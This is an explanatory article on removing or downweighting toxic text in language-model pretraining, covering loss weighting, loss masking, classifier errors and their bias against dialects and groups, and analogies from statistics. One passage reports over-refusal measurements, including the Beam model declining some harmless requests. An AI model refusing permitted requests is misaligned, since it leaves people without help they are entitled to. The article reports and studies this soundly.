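# Downweighting or Removing Objectionable Text in Language Model Pretraining

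## What it means to remove a document or give it less weight

Most of the text that large language models learn from comes from the open web, which contains insults, instructions for causing harm, spam and garbled pages as well as encyclopedias, news and computer code. Objectionable text is any toxic, dangerous or low-quality text that a developer may not want a model to imitate or learn from. A developer can delete such text before training (hard removal), keep it but give it less weight (soft downweighting), or keep it in the model's input without training the model to produce it.

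Deletion has long been the usual choice. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, describe a common workflow in which developers filter for quality, remove duplicates and then filter for toxicity. They also report that in earlier experiments, toxicity filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at identifying it. A model needs this ability to moderate a forum or refuse a harmful request, so it matters whether reducing the weight of toxic text preserves it better than deletion does. Few experiments have varied the weight itself. Most compare a model trained on more toxic text with a model trained on less.

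### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next at each position in a document. The next-token loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss, which makes the model more likely to produce text like its training text.

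Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In post-training, developers first train the model on requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). Models learn most of their refusals in post-training, though it is much smaller than pretraining. The American company Reflection AI pretrained Beam, an openly downloadable model, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

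### The weighted loss

Ordinary pretraining counts every token's loss equally. A developer who wants some documents to count for less can give each document *d* a weight *w*:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\sum_d w_d \sum_{i=1}^{T_d} -\log p_\theta(x_{d,i}\mid x_{d,<i})}{\sum_d w_d\,T_d}$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, *T* is the number of tokens in the document, and the inner sum adds up the losses from predicting each token from the ones before it. A weight of 1 keeps the document as it is, a weight of 0 removes it from the sum, and anything in between is soft downweighting. Developers must remove illegal material whatever the effect on learning.

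A worked example helps to show what a weight does. Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents of equal length, 50,000 of them objectionable.

| Weight on objectionable documents | Their effective number | Effective size of the corpus | Their effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 975,000 | 2.56% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 960,000 | 1.04% |
| 0 | 0 | 950,000 | 0% |

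If 5% of the documents are objectionable and each is given weight 0.2, their effective share is slightly above 1%, because downweighting them also reduces the total weight of the corpus. In general, if a fraction *p* of the documents is objectionable and each has weight *w*, while the rest have weight 1, the effective share is *wp* / (1 − *p* + *wp*).

### Sampling, loss and visibility

A developer can decide separately how often a text enters training, how much its loss counts when it does, and whether later tokens can use it as context. A single weight does not distinguish these decisions, and the main treatments combine them differently.

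| Treatment | Enters training | Loss weight | Visible as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | As often as other text | 1 | Yes |
| Hard removal | Never | None | No |
| Soft downweighting by sampling | Less often | 1 | Yes, when sampled |
| Soft downweighting by loss | As often as other text | Between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Loss masking | As often as other text | 0 | Yes |
| Token removal | As a placeholder | 0 | No |

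The two forms of soft downweighting have the same average effect on the loss, but they expose the model to different text. Suppose the developer trains on the example corpus for one pass. Sampling the objectionable documents at a rate of 0.2 trains the model on about 10,000 of them at full weight and leaves out the other 40,000. Scaling their loss by 0.2 trains it on all 50,000, each at a fifth of full weight.

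This is also why an experiment that varies the amount of toxic text does not test the effect of changing its weight. A developer who deletes 40,000 objectionable documents and keeps the remaining 10,000 at weight 1 reaches the same 1.04%. In a single pass, sampling at 0.2 amounts to the same deletion, with the documents chosen at random, so findings about amount carry over fairly directly to sampling. They carry over to a scaled loss only if a model learns about as much from one text at weight 1 as from five at weight 0.2, which the formula does not guarantee.

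### Why zero loss weight is not removal

If a user posts an insult in a forum thread and a moderator replies explaining why it breaks the rules, hard removal of the insult leaves the reply without the post it answers. Loss masking keeps the insult as context but gives its tokens zero weight, and trains the model as usual on the reply. The model isn't trained to write the insult, but it can still learn to recognize that kind of remark, because doing so helps it predict the reply.

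*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that labels each token as high-risk or low-risk. One version sets the loss on high-risk tokens to zero, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The model still computes an internal representation of each high-risk token, and later low-risk tokens draw on it through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. Training therefore shapes the representations of high-risk tokens only so far as they help predict the low-risk text that follows.

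In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two roles that each token plays. It is first a target, which the model learns to predict, and then context, which the model learns to use in predicting later tokens. A token's own loss covers only the target role. To test the roles separately, they replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong ones, either only in the targets, only in the context, or in both. Wrong tokens that fitted the preceding text raised the loss on clean text less than random ones did when used as targets, but more when used as context. Masking the loss at exactly the corrupted positions did not reduce the harm from these plausible errors, while flagging the same positions as unreliable in the input reduced it by about 40%. The experiment shows that a token with no loss of its own can still change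 what a model learns, but it does not measure the effect of masked abuse, because the replacements were errors rather than toxic passages.

Loss masking and deletion have the same effect on next-token learning in one common case, when every token in a document has zero weight and no other document can draw on it. The document then contributes nothing to the loss. Whether other documents can draw on it depends on how the developer packs the data. Reflection AI joined documents into sequences of 16,384 tokens, but let each token use only tokens from its own document. A zero-weight document in such a sequence takes up computing time but doesn't affect what the model learns from the other documents. Without that restriction, it would serve as context for whatever came next in the sequence. Loss masking therefore differs from deletion mainly when it is applied to passages inside documents that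 the model otherwise learns from.

Token removal replaces unwanted tokens with a placeholder, so that, unlike with loss masking, the model doesn't read them or learn to predict them. This makes the later text somewhat less coherent. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In their largest models, restoring the missing ability by further training took roughly four times as many tokens after token removal as after loss masking.

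### Four outcomes to keep apart

Changing the weight of objectionable text can affect what a model recognizes, what it writes, which requests it refuses and what facts it can supply. One of these can improve while another gets worse, so each needs its own test.

Recognition is a model's ability to tell harmful text from harmless text. Researchers often measure it with a linear probe. They run labelled texts through the model, record its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while making a prediction), and fit a simple classifier to predict the labels from them. A probe can do little more than take a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the activations must already encode the distinction in a form that is easy to use. Wang and colleagues fitted probes on 8,000 online comments from the CivilComments dataset, half of them toxic, and tested them on 2,000 more. They scored the probes by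 AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Some researchers instead fine-tune the whole model as a classifier on labelled examples. The result reflects what the model learns from those examples as well as from pretraining, so it can hide a difference that a probe would show.

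Toxic generation is a model's tendency to write toxic text, with or without a provoking prompt. The standard test is *RealToxicityPrompts*, by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web text, cut each in half, and used the first half as a prompt. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt from a model and scored them with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Two figures summarize the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 even on prompts that were not toxic.

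Both figures depend on the number of attempts, since 25 attempts give more chances of a bad result than one. Wang and colleagues generated only one continuation for each of 2,000 of the same prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, so their numbers are not comparable with those from 2020.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained its toxicity scorer, Perspective, without notice. When researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Toxicity scores from different years are therefore comparable only if all the texts are rescored with the same version. Researchers have also used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so any kind of abuse it misses stays in the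 corpus and then goes undetected when the model is graded. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which no one will be able to reproduce the old scores.

Researchers measure both how often a model declines harmful requests and how often it declines harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. If they measured only the first, a model that declined everything would look perfectly safe. Reflection AI tested Beam on conversations in 15 categories of harm, with human-written requests ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of the harmless ones. The compliance rate depended heavily on the type of harmless request, at 87.7% for plainly innocent requests and 70.8% for permissible ones that touched on something sensitive. On 100,000 prompts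 from real users, most of them about nothing dangerous, Beam refused 2.3%.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on post-training. During reinforcement learning, the model that supplied Beam's safety behaviour became 8.3% better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests and 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones. Comparing two pretraining policies is therefore informative only if both models get the same post-training.

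Dangerous knowledge is what a model could contribute to serious harm if it answered, and researchers measure it with exams. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting that could be used for medicine or misused. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Beam scored 52% on the 107 questions that need no images, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection AI's scoring of this test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't distinguish refusals from a lack of knowledge.

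A model can also lack knowledge of a subject but still recognize text about it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and filtered it out of pretraining. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but linear probes could separate medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model.

### What developers disclose

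Recent model reports describe the removal of unsafe text only briefly. Reflection AI filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" material out of Beam's pretraining corpus and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The company does not report how much it removed, and it leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs.

It gives far more detail about quality, where it combined removal with graded weights. It sorted English web text into twenty quality tiers, discarded the lowest eleven, and repeated the better surviving tiers more often, up to about twice. The nine tiers it kept held 45% of the web tokens. Repeating the better text downweights the rest, because only the ratios between weights in the formula matter. In tests on smaller models, this schedule made training about 10% more efficient than sampling the surviving tiers evenly.

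Beam's post-training also included a form of loss masking. In some training conversations, the earlier turns contained material that broke Reflection AI's safety policy. The company left those turns visible to the model but trained it only on the last turn, so that it would learn to recover and refuse.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the pretraining filter for its Gemma 4 models in one sentence, which lists reducing the risk of unwanted or unsafe output among the aims. Elsewhere the company says it also removed certain personal information and other sensitive data. It gives no thresholds, quantities or weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that published model descriptions often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took, which makes filtering methods hard to compare.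 Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the objectionable share of a released model's training text was closer to 5%, 1% or zero.

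## Scoring the text and allowing for the classifier's mistakes

Even developers can only estimate that share. A pretraining corpus is too large for people to read, so developers score each text with software, and the estimate depends on which software they use. In C4, a cleaned web corpus from 2020, 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective, according to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the judge and classed 2.1% of a million C4 pages as toxic. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports 5.75%, using a classifier that marks a whole document as toxic if any sentence in it is.

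### Word lists, classifiers and language models as judges

The simplest filter is a list of words. C4's builders deleted every page containing any word from a list originally made to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. A list also misses abuse that contains no listed word. Adding words reduces such misses but deletes more text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a word list for finding writing about AI turning against people. The list had to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data, and it also caught articles on software, biology and military affairs.

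A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages. The developers removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. Such a rule removes a fixed share of documents regardless of how many are toxic, so it deletes harmless pages from a clean collection and leaves toxic ones in a dirty collection.

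A language model can instead judge pages by following written instructions. Mendu and colleagues wrote such instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, then trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages that GPT-4o had labelled. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model without instructions. They added a hateful sentence after the opening of each document and calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence. A high probability suggests that the document expresses similar views.

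A classifier can score a document, a sentence or a token. If one flagged sentence is enough to flag a whole document, long documents are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000, independently of the others. It will then wrongly flag about 5% of harmless documents with 50 sentences and 39% of those with 500. Token-level scores, which Rathi and Radford used, let a developer downweight or remove one passage and keep the rest of the document, though token labels also contain errors.

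### Toxic pages and pages about toxic things

Developers choose a threshold and flag every document that scores above it. Recall is the share of objectionable documents that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are objectionable. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags. A lower threshold raises recall and the false positive rate, and usually lowers precision. When Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 at Perspective scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, they kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

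Precision can be very low. In the experiment by Ngo and colleagues, human readers judged only 9.43% of the text proposed for removal to be harmful. They judged 83.16% harmless, and judged that another 5.86% explained harmful views or argued against them.

A filter that treats explanations of abuse as abuse removes text that could teach a model to recognize it. Mendu and colleagues therefore sort pages into three classes. Toxic pages promote or enable harm, topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, and safe pages do neither. For example, a page that romanticizes suicide is toxic, while clinical guidance on preventing suicide is topical. Topical pages outnumber toxic ones in both filtered corpora the team examined.

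| Corpus | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o, given instructions for the task, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective. The same instructions worked poorly with other models, and Google's Gemma 2 27B found only 23% of the toxic pages. HarmFormer had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81, but it was tested against GPT-4o's labels rather than human ones, so these figures don't account for GPT-4o's mistakes. Its precision for hate and violence was only 0.59. Most of its false positives were pages that reported a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it.

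These precision figures don't apply to a raw crawl, where toxic pages are much rarer and most harmless pages are easier to recognize. Mendu and colleagues also haven't trained a model on text filtered this way, so the benefit of keeping topical pages is reasonable to expect but not yet shown.

### What the errors do to a weight

Suppose a filter has 90% recall and a 3% false positive rate on the example corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 50,000 of them objectionable. It flags 45,000 objectionable documents and 28,500 harmless ones, 73,500 in all, so its precision is 61%. Even a 3% false positive rate produces this many false positives because harmless documents are 19 times as common as objectionable ones.

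Removing everything flagged leaves 5,000 objectionable documents among 926,500, or 0.54%. Giving flagged text a weight of 0.2 instead leaves an effective objectionable share of about 1.49%, compared with 1.04% for a perfect filter at the same weight. It also keeps a fifth of the wrongly flagged text, equivalent to 5,700 documents. But downweighting doesn't make the filter more accurate, so under either policy the developer loses the equivalent of 0.63 harmless documents for each objectionable one removed.

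A weight that depends on the score can do better than a flat one, because it treats doubtful cases more gently. Suppose the score *s* is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the documents scored 0.3 really are objectionable, and so on for every score. A developer who would give objectionable documents weight 0.2 and harmless ones weight 1 can use the average of the two, according to their probabilities:

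$$w(s)=0.2\,s+1\,(1-s)=1-0.8\,s$$

Suppose 38,250 of the flagged documents score 0.9, the other 35,250 score 0.3, and the unflagged documents all score about 0.005. Their weights are then 0.28, 0.76 and almost 1, respectively.

| Policy | Effective objectionable share | Harmless text lost, in documents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything flagged | 0.54% | 28,500 |
| Weight 0.2 on everything flagged | 1.49% | 22,800 |
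| Weight 1 − 0.8*s* on every document | 2.36% | 12,654 |
| Remove only documents scored 0.9 | 1.62% | 3,825 |

The smooth weight removes the equivalent of 0.46 harmless documents for each objectionable one, an improvement on 0.63. Removing only the highest-scoring documents still does better, because it removes more objectionable text and loses less harmless text. If only these two quantities matter and the score is calibrated and finely graded, removing every document above a well-chosen threshold does at least as well as any smooth weight. Smooth weights therefore need some other justification, such as a model learning to recognize harmful text from the examples that remain.

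Smooth weights are also more sensitive to bad calibration. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.7 to the documents that should score 0.3. Any threshold between 0.005 and 0.7 still flags the same documents, because thresholding depends only on their order. The smooth weight depends on the score itself, so it falls from 0.76 to 0.44, and the 24,675 harmless documents in that group lose 56% of their weight instead of 24%.

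Even a calibrated score may not measure what the developer cares about. Welbl and colleagues point out that a Perspective score is the probability that a text is toxic, not a measure of how toxic it is. A weight that falls as this score rises penalizes an obvious but mild insult more than a veiled threat that the classifier scores lower.

Calibration can also fail when the text changes. After Welbl and colleagues applied their strongest detoxification measures, human raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores Perspective gave the models' output. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports a similar problem with dialects in filters for image-generation prompts. One filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 32.37% of their equivalents in African American English, where its average score was 0.14 higher. However, the same filter flagged fewer prompts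 in one other dialect, and a different filter missed more toxic prompts when they were in dialect.

### Who bears the false positives

Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model trained on tweets to sort web pages by variety of English. They found that C4's word list had removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English. The sorting is unreliable. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers checked C4 pages that the same model had assigned to African American English and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a mixture of pages written in the dialect and pages that only share some of its vocabulary.

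*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traced the bias to classifiers' training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake harmless sentences for abuse. Many real insults also target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining and measured its perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Under one method, perplexity on harmless tweets rose by a factor of 2.1 for those in White-aligned English and 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities. The methods they tested steered or retrained a finished model, so these numbers don't measure the effect of a pretraining filter.

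Welbl and colleagues tested pretraining filters by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents above each of their three Perspective thresholds, and comparing them with a model trained on all of C4. Filtering raised the loss on every group's text, but more on tweets in African American English than on those in White-aligned English. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered models had a higher loss on text about female actors than on text about male actors.

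Newer filters show similar patterns. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text, and 13 scored African American English in a way that made it less likely to be kept. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) studied the people mentioned in web text by linking names in five samples of about 103,000 Common Crawl documents to records of gender and origin. Its "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each harm filter removed.

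| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |

Women lost a larger share than men of the same origin in nine of the ten comparisons. Not all of these removals were mistakes, since the most common occupation among the Western women removed was pornographic actor. The filters also disagreed about what to remove, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged.

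Stranisci and Hardmeier also reviewed 55 technical reports and found few attempts to limit such effects. They name one exception, *Dolma* (2024), in which Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues checked their toxicity classifier on comments from different English-speaking countries.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen requests and answers once a system is in use. It examines 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Dolma's classifier showed no such gap, flagging 20.5% of transgender mentions and 23.0% of cisgender mentions. Because some filter had already flagged every sentence,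 these rates show how the filters differ in the groups they flag, but they don't give the chance that an ordinary sentence about a transgender person will be flagged.

In the same audit, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so this figure isn't a false positive rate for the web. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still keep it.

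### Whether a partial weight reduces the harm

Giving all flagged pages the same partial weight narrows the gap between groups but doesn't close it. If a filter flags 42% of pages in one dialect and 6.2% in another, as C4's word list did, removing the flagged pages cuts the ratio of the first dialect to the second to 62% of its original value. Weighting those pages at 0.2 instead cuts the ratio to 70%, and weighting them at 0.5 cuts it to 82%.

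A smooth weight can harm pages that a threshold would leave alone. If a classifier scores every page in a dialect 0.14 too high, each page's weight, 1 − 0.8*s*, falls by an extra 11% of full weight. A threshold affects only the pages that the error pushes across it, but it removes those pages entirely. This is a practical concern because Deas and colleagues compared average scores and found them shifted against the dialect they studied. Developers could compensate by raising the weight of an affected dialect, if they could identify it reliably.

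This arithmetic covers only how much text remains. A model might learn a dialect much better, or hardly better, from many pages at low weight than from the few left after deletion. No published experiment appears to have measured the difference. The audits tested removal, and Welbl and colleagues varied the threshold but not the weight.

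## What statistics says about dropping observations

Statisticians were choosing between dropping data and downweighting it long before anyone trained a language model. Their results explain when dropping is better and what its drawbacks are. They also explain why giving objectionable text a weight of 0.2 can greatly change what a model writes after an ordinary sentence but barely change what it writes after an insult.

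### One bad number in seven

Suppose seven households report how many eggs they use in a week, and their answers are 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 80. The mean is 20, although six of the seven answers are 12 or less. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few extreme values can't badly distort, and it offers several ways to handle the 80.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 80 leaves five values with a mean of 10.4. A winsorized mean replaces the extreme values with the nearest remaining values. The 8 becomes a 9, the 80 becomes a 12, and the mean is 10.43.

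Peter Huber's 1964 method keeps every value unchanged but gives less weight to those far from the estimate. A value within a chosen distance *k* of the estimate gets weight 1, and a value at a greater distance *r* gets weight *k*/*r*. The weights and the estimate depend on each other, so software recalculates them in turn until both settle. With *k* = 3, the estimate settles at 10.5, and the 80, which is 69.5 away, gets a weight of 3/69.5, or about 0.04.

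The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a highest answer of 17.

| Method | Treatment of the highest answer | Estimate with 80 | Estimate with 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Full weight | 20 | 11 |
| Dropping only the highest answer | Removed | 10 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean | Removed, along with the lowest | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Winsorized mean | Replaced by 12 | 10.43 | 10.43 |
| Huber's weights | Weight 0.04 for 80, 0.46 for 17 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

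If the 80 was written by mistake, dropping only that value works best, because that gives the mean of the six good answers. Huber's weight shrinks as the distance grows, but weight times distance always equals *k*, so an outlier keeps pulling on the estimate with the same small force. Some later methods use weights that fall to zero for values far enough away.

But a household could well use 17 eggs. If that answer is correct, the true average for the seven households is 11. Dropping the answer gives 10, which is too low by 1, and Huber's weights halve that error. Dropping a value is therefore better when it is certainly wrong, but reducing its weight is safer when it may be genuine.

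Dropping a fixed share also leaves outliers in the sample when there are more of them than the rule removes. If an eighth household also answers 80, removing one value from each end leaves one 80 and gives a mean of 22, while Huber's estimate rises only to 11. The Apertus developers' rule of removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language can fail in the same way.

The comparison with toxic text is imperfect. An answer of 80 eggs is probably a mistake, but a toxic forum post is a true sample of how some people write. Even in ordinary data analysis, extreme values can be informative, as Wheeler argues in *Outliers Are Pure Gold!* (2025). Huber's weights also depend on how far a value lies from the others, which is a poor guide to toxicity. A string of familiar insults is easy to predict, so a rule that downweighted surprising text would leave the insults alone and downweight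 unusual poetry instead.

The two problems also differ because all seven households contribute to one average, while a language model learns a prediction for every context. Deleting toxic documents removes nearly all the evidence about some contexts and none about others. This is more like the problem in studies that compare different kinds of people.

### Dropping people from a study

Researchers often can't randomly assign people to a job-training program to learn whether it raises earnings, so they compare participants with similar people who didn't take part. The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, in this case the training. If the score is 0.01, only one in 100 people with those characteristics receives the training, and that person has to represent the other 99, so a few such people can dominate the result.

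*Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) shows when dropping people with extreme propensity scores makes estimates more precise. For a wide range of distributions, the paper found that dropping everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9 works nearly as well as using the best possible cutoff.

An earlier and longer version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), explains the gain with two groups. If *n* people share a propensity score *e*, and σ² is the variance of their outcomes, the variance of the estimated effect is

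$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,e\,(1-e)}$$

Suppose 500 people have a score of 0.5 and another 500 have a score of 0.01, so only about five people in the second group receive the training. The variance of the estimated effect is 0.008σ² in the first group and 0.202σ² in the second. Averaging the two estimates gives a variance of 0.0525σ². Dropping the second group leaves a variance of 0.008σ², so discarding half the sample cuts the variance by a factor of more than six.

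Crump and colleagues also derived a soft alternative, which weights each person in proportion to *e*(1 − *e*). If outcomes vary equally in every group, no other weighting based on people's characteristics gives a lower variance. In the example, the people who scored 0.01 keep 4% of the total weight, and the variance falls slightly further, to 0.0077σ². As with dropping, the result is almost entirely about the other 500 people.

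The effect was far larger in real data. Crump and colleagues compared 185 participants in a job-training program with 2,490 people from a national survey. In the year before the program, the survey group had earned $19,060 on average and the trainees $1,530. The best cutoff removed 2,363 of the 2,675 people and lowered the standard error of the estimated effect from 637.90 to 1.69. The estimate moved from −14.75 to −1.17, and a looser cutoff gave +4.97. Most of the estimates were small compared with their standard errors, so the change of sign is weak evidence that the program affected the groups differently, but the estimates still describe different sets of people. Crump and colleagues don't claim that the people who remain are of special interest, and they recommend reporting the narrower estimate alongside the original one.

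This change of population is the main drawback of trimming. In a simulation in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025), the untrimmed estimate became very imprecise as the two groups overlapped less, but it still fluctuated around the true effect, while the trimmed estimate drifted away from it. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) notes that the change of population does not matter if the treatment affects everyone equally. It also shows that researchers may have to drop a large share of people when they take many characteristics into account. This problem may be worse for documents, which differ in far more ways than the participants in most studies.

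Trimming can also leave a population that is hard to describe. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) notes that researchers often can't succinctly explain to a layperson which patients remain. A toxicity filter creates the same difficulty because it leaves the text that a particular classifier scored below a particular threshold, and the audits of such filters show that this isn't the same as civil text.

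Researchers who can choose whom to study may accept a narrower question. When policy has already fixed the population, poor overlap is not in itself a reason to change it, according to *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (2026). The developer of a public assistant is usually in this position, because people will send the assistant insults, threats and requests for help with causing harm whatever its training text contained.

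### What no later weight can restore

Positivity is the condition that everyone in the target population, whatever their characteristics, has a nonzero probability of receiving each treatment. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives the example of a drug that doctors know to be unsafe for some patients, such as penicillin for people allergic to it. Apart from medical mistakes, no allergic patient takes the drug, so the data can't show its effect on them.

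Their numerical example has 246 people in four groups. All 15 people in one group took the treatment, so the sample contains no evidence of what happens to that group without it. The standard method divides each outcome by the estimated probability of the treatment that the person received. For untreated people in this group, that would mean dividing by zero.

The gap may be due to chance. If each person in the group has a 1% chance of going untreated, there is an 86% chance that all 15 will take the treatment, and a larger sample would eventually include someone untreated. But if people like this always take the treatment, no sample will include an untreated one, however large it is. Zivich and colleagues point out that the data look the same in both cases, so a researcher needs outside knowledge to tell them apart.

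When the probability really is zero, the researcher can study a narrower population, ask a different question or use a model to extrapolate from other groups. Extrapolation requires an assumption that can't be tested without data from the missing group, and flexible machine learning doesn't remove the need for it. Zivich and colleagues fitted a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to estimate the missing probability in their example. It gave a usable estimate when each final branch had to contain at least ten people, but when the minimum was five it could return zero, which made the calculation fail.

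For a language model, the corresponding idea is support, the set of texts that have a nonzero chance of appearing in training. Soft downweighting makes some texts less likely but leaves the support unchanged, while hard removal shrinks it. A developer can therefore undo downweighting, but not removal, by reweighting the training data. The importance weight of a text is its frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the sample. A developer who sampled toxic documents at a rate of 0.2 can restore their original influence, on average, by giving each remaining one a weight of 5. After complete removal, the denominator is zero and no weight can restore that influence. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* describes the same obstacle in clinical trials when no similar participants remain to be reweighted.

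Sampling can also eliminate a rare kind of text by chance. If a corpus contains only three documents of some kind and the developer keeps each with probability 0.2, all three disappear 51% of the time. Scaling down the loss on those documents instead keeps all three in the training data.

Filters make mistakes, so they rarely remove a whole category. The filter with 90% recall in the earlier example missed 5,000 of the 50,000 objectionable documents. Giving those 5,000 a weight of 10 would restore the original quantity of objectionable text but not the original mixture, because they are the ones the filter failed to recognize. Veiled threats might be overrepresented and blatant abuse almost absent.

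### Where the weight cancels

A weight on documents changes the mixture of text that a model learns to imitate. If document *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*) and has weight *w*(*x*), and documents are of equal length, weighted training targets the distribution

$$q(x)=\frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'} w(x')\,p(x')}$$

The sum in the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To find the effect on next-token prediction, take an opening *c* and a possible continuation *y*. In the weighted mixture, the probability that *y* follows *c* is the total weight of the documents that begin with *c* and continue with *y*, divided by the total weight of all documents that begin with *c*. This simplifies to

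$$q(y\mid c)=p(y\mid c)\,\frac{\bar w(c,y)}{\bar w(c)}$$

Here $\bar w(c,y)$ is the average weight of the documents in which *y* follows *c*, and $\bar w(c)$ is the average weight of all documents that open with *c*. The weights therefore change a prediction only if the average weight depends on which *y* follows *c*.

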